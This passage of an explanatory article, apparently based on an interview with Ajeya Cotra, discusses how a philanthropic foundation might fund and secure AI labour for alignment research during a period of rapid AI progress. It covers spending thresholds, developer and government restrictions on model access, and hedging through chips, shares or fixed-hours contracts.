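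Her proposal begins with much smaller steps. The foundation would repeatedly test how much of its own work and its grantees' work AI could do. It would account separately for what it spends on AI for grantees and check whether that share of its spending was rising as fast as AI's abilities. If AI became very good at mathematics, for example, the foundation could shift its technical grants toward mathematical safety research, where each dollar would buy more. It already paid for many grantees' AI subscriptions and model use, so some of the accounting could start immediately.

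Wiblin could imagine a foundation's leaders hesitating for a long time because they might spend $10 billion in response to early signs of an intelligence explosion, then find that it was a false alarm and they had nothing left. Cotra agreed that this was plausible.

Suppose a dollar spent in a real crunch time does as much good as ten dollars spent in ordinary years, and a dollar spent on a false alarm is wasted. A foundation should then spend if it thinks the chance of a real crunch time is above about 9%. At that threshold, its leaders would expect to be wrong most of the time, which is hard for any institution to accept. They could reduce the risk by spending in stages, and money spent too early would still buy some useful research.

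Cotra also worried about whether the foundation would recognise when to act. If AI had already taken over much of the foundation's work, its AI team might have the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45, and everyone would know from experience how useful AI was. But AI might become excellent at alignment experiments while remaining bad at judging grants. Staff would then have little personal sense that anything had changed, just when they most needed to act.

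Her own grantmaking shows the trade-off between speed and diligence. After the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022, she made about 50 emergency grants in roughly six weeks, but couldn't look closely at any of them. She later ran a much more careful programme that awarded $25 million for tests of AI agents. A billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would be 40 times as large, and someone would still have to decide which problems the agents should work on and whether to believe their results. Her foundation hasn't shown that it can be both quick and careful at that scale.

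Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have publicly committed a specific sum or share of its grants to buying AI labour since the interview. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", or protection against risks from AI, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. That is half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. But the foundation didn't specify in the announcement how much would go to resilience, which could include a lot of security work and very little alignment.

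### Whether the best models will be for sale

A foundation with billions of dollars might still be unable to buy the AI labour it wants. Cotra expects the leading models to be on sale at the start of crunch time, while competition is close. Later, a company well ahead of its rivals might sell only a weaker model that is just good enough to beat their products.

Anthropic has already restricted outsiders' access for safety reasons, by delaying the general release of Mythos and limiting what Fable 5 could do in frontier AI research. The limits on Fable 5 matter more for alignment, because an outside alignment team would want to buy many of the skills that also speed up capabilities research.

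Governments can also cut off access to models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls by the end of the month but said it might reconsider. A foundation that had replaced its researchers with agents running on one of those models would have lost most of its workforce without warning.

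Public institutions have better access to AI models than foundations in some respects. The UK institute can test leading models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, on top of £100 million in public money. The government is therefore already combining public money with donated AI labour to support protective work. But the companies chose which project to support, and access for testing a model doesn't necessarily include enough use to run a large research programme.

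Governments and foundations could work together. According to IFP, a bill in Congress called the EPIC Act would create a nonprofit through which philanthropists and companies could support CAISSI's parent institute. A foundation could then provide money quickly while officials negotiated access. The nonprofit would need to strictly limit donations from developers, since CAISSI tests their models.

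### Owning chips or shares

Even if the best models are for sale, the opportunity cost of compute may make them too expensive. Cotra suggested that a foundation protect itself by owning assets that gain value as compute becomes more expensive. It could buy shares in Nvidia or other companies that profit from AI. It could also buy chips, rent them out, and take them back for safety research in crunch time.

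Suppose a foundation wants to buy compute in the future that would cost $1 billion today. If the price quadruples, it will need $4 billion. If it has put $1 billion into shares that also quadruple, it can still buy all of it. If the shares only double, it can buy half.

The shares might well rise less than the price of compute, because share prices depend on expected profits over many years, while compute prices depend on what buyers will pay now. Investors may also have foreseen the boom, in which case much of the gain would come before the foundation buys. If a government restricted AI development in an emergency, the shares could fall just as the foundation needed to sell them. Owning a lot of AI shares also gives a safety funder a financial interest in faster AI progress. The OpenAI Foundation already has this problem, since much of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

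Buying chips avoids some of these problems because the foundation would have its own computing power, whatever the market price. But chips age quickly and need power and staff. As Cotra pointed out, the foundation would also have to make a deal with a developer to run the latest models on them. Developers guard their model weights closely and may refuse to put them in somebody else's data centre. Without a deal, the foundation could run freely downloadable models, which Epoch AI estimates trail the best closed ones by about four months. Today that may be good enough for many experiments. But if AI research sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would amount to more than three years of progress at the current pace.

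A foundation or government could instead sign contracts now for a fixed amount of work by a developer's best model, including any model the developer uses only internally. The contracts should specify hours of use rather than an amount of money, because if prices quadrupled, £200 million in ordinary credits would buy only what £50 million buys today. A developer would probably charge a lot for such a promise, and it could still break the contract and pay damages if the compute became valuable enough. Its willingness to sign would at least give outsiders some evidence of whether it intends to share its AI labour when that labour is most valuable.
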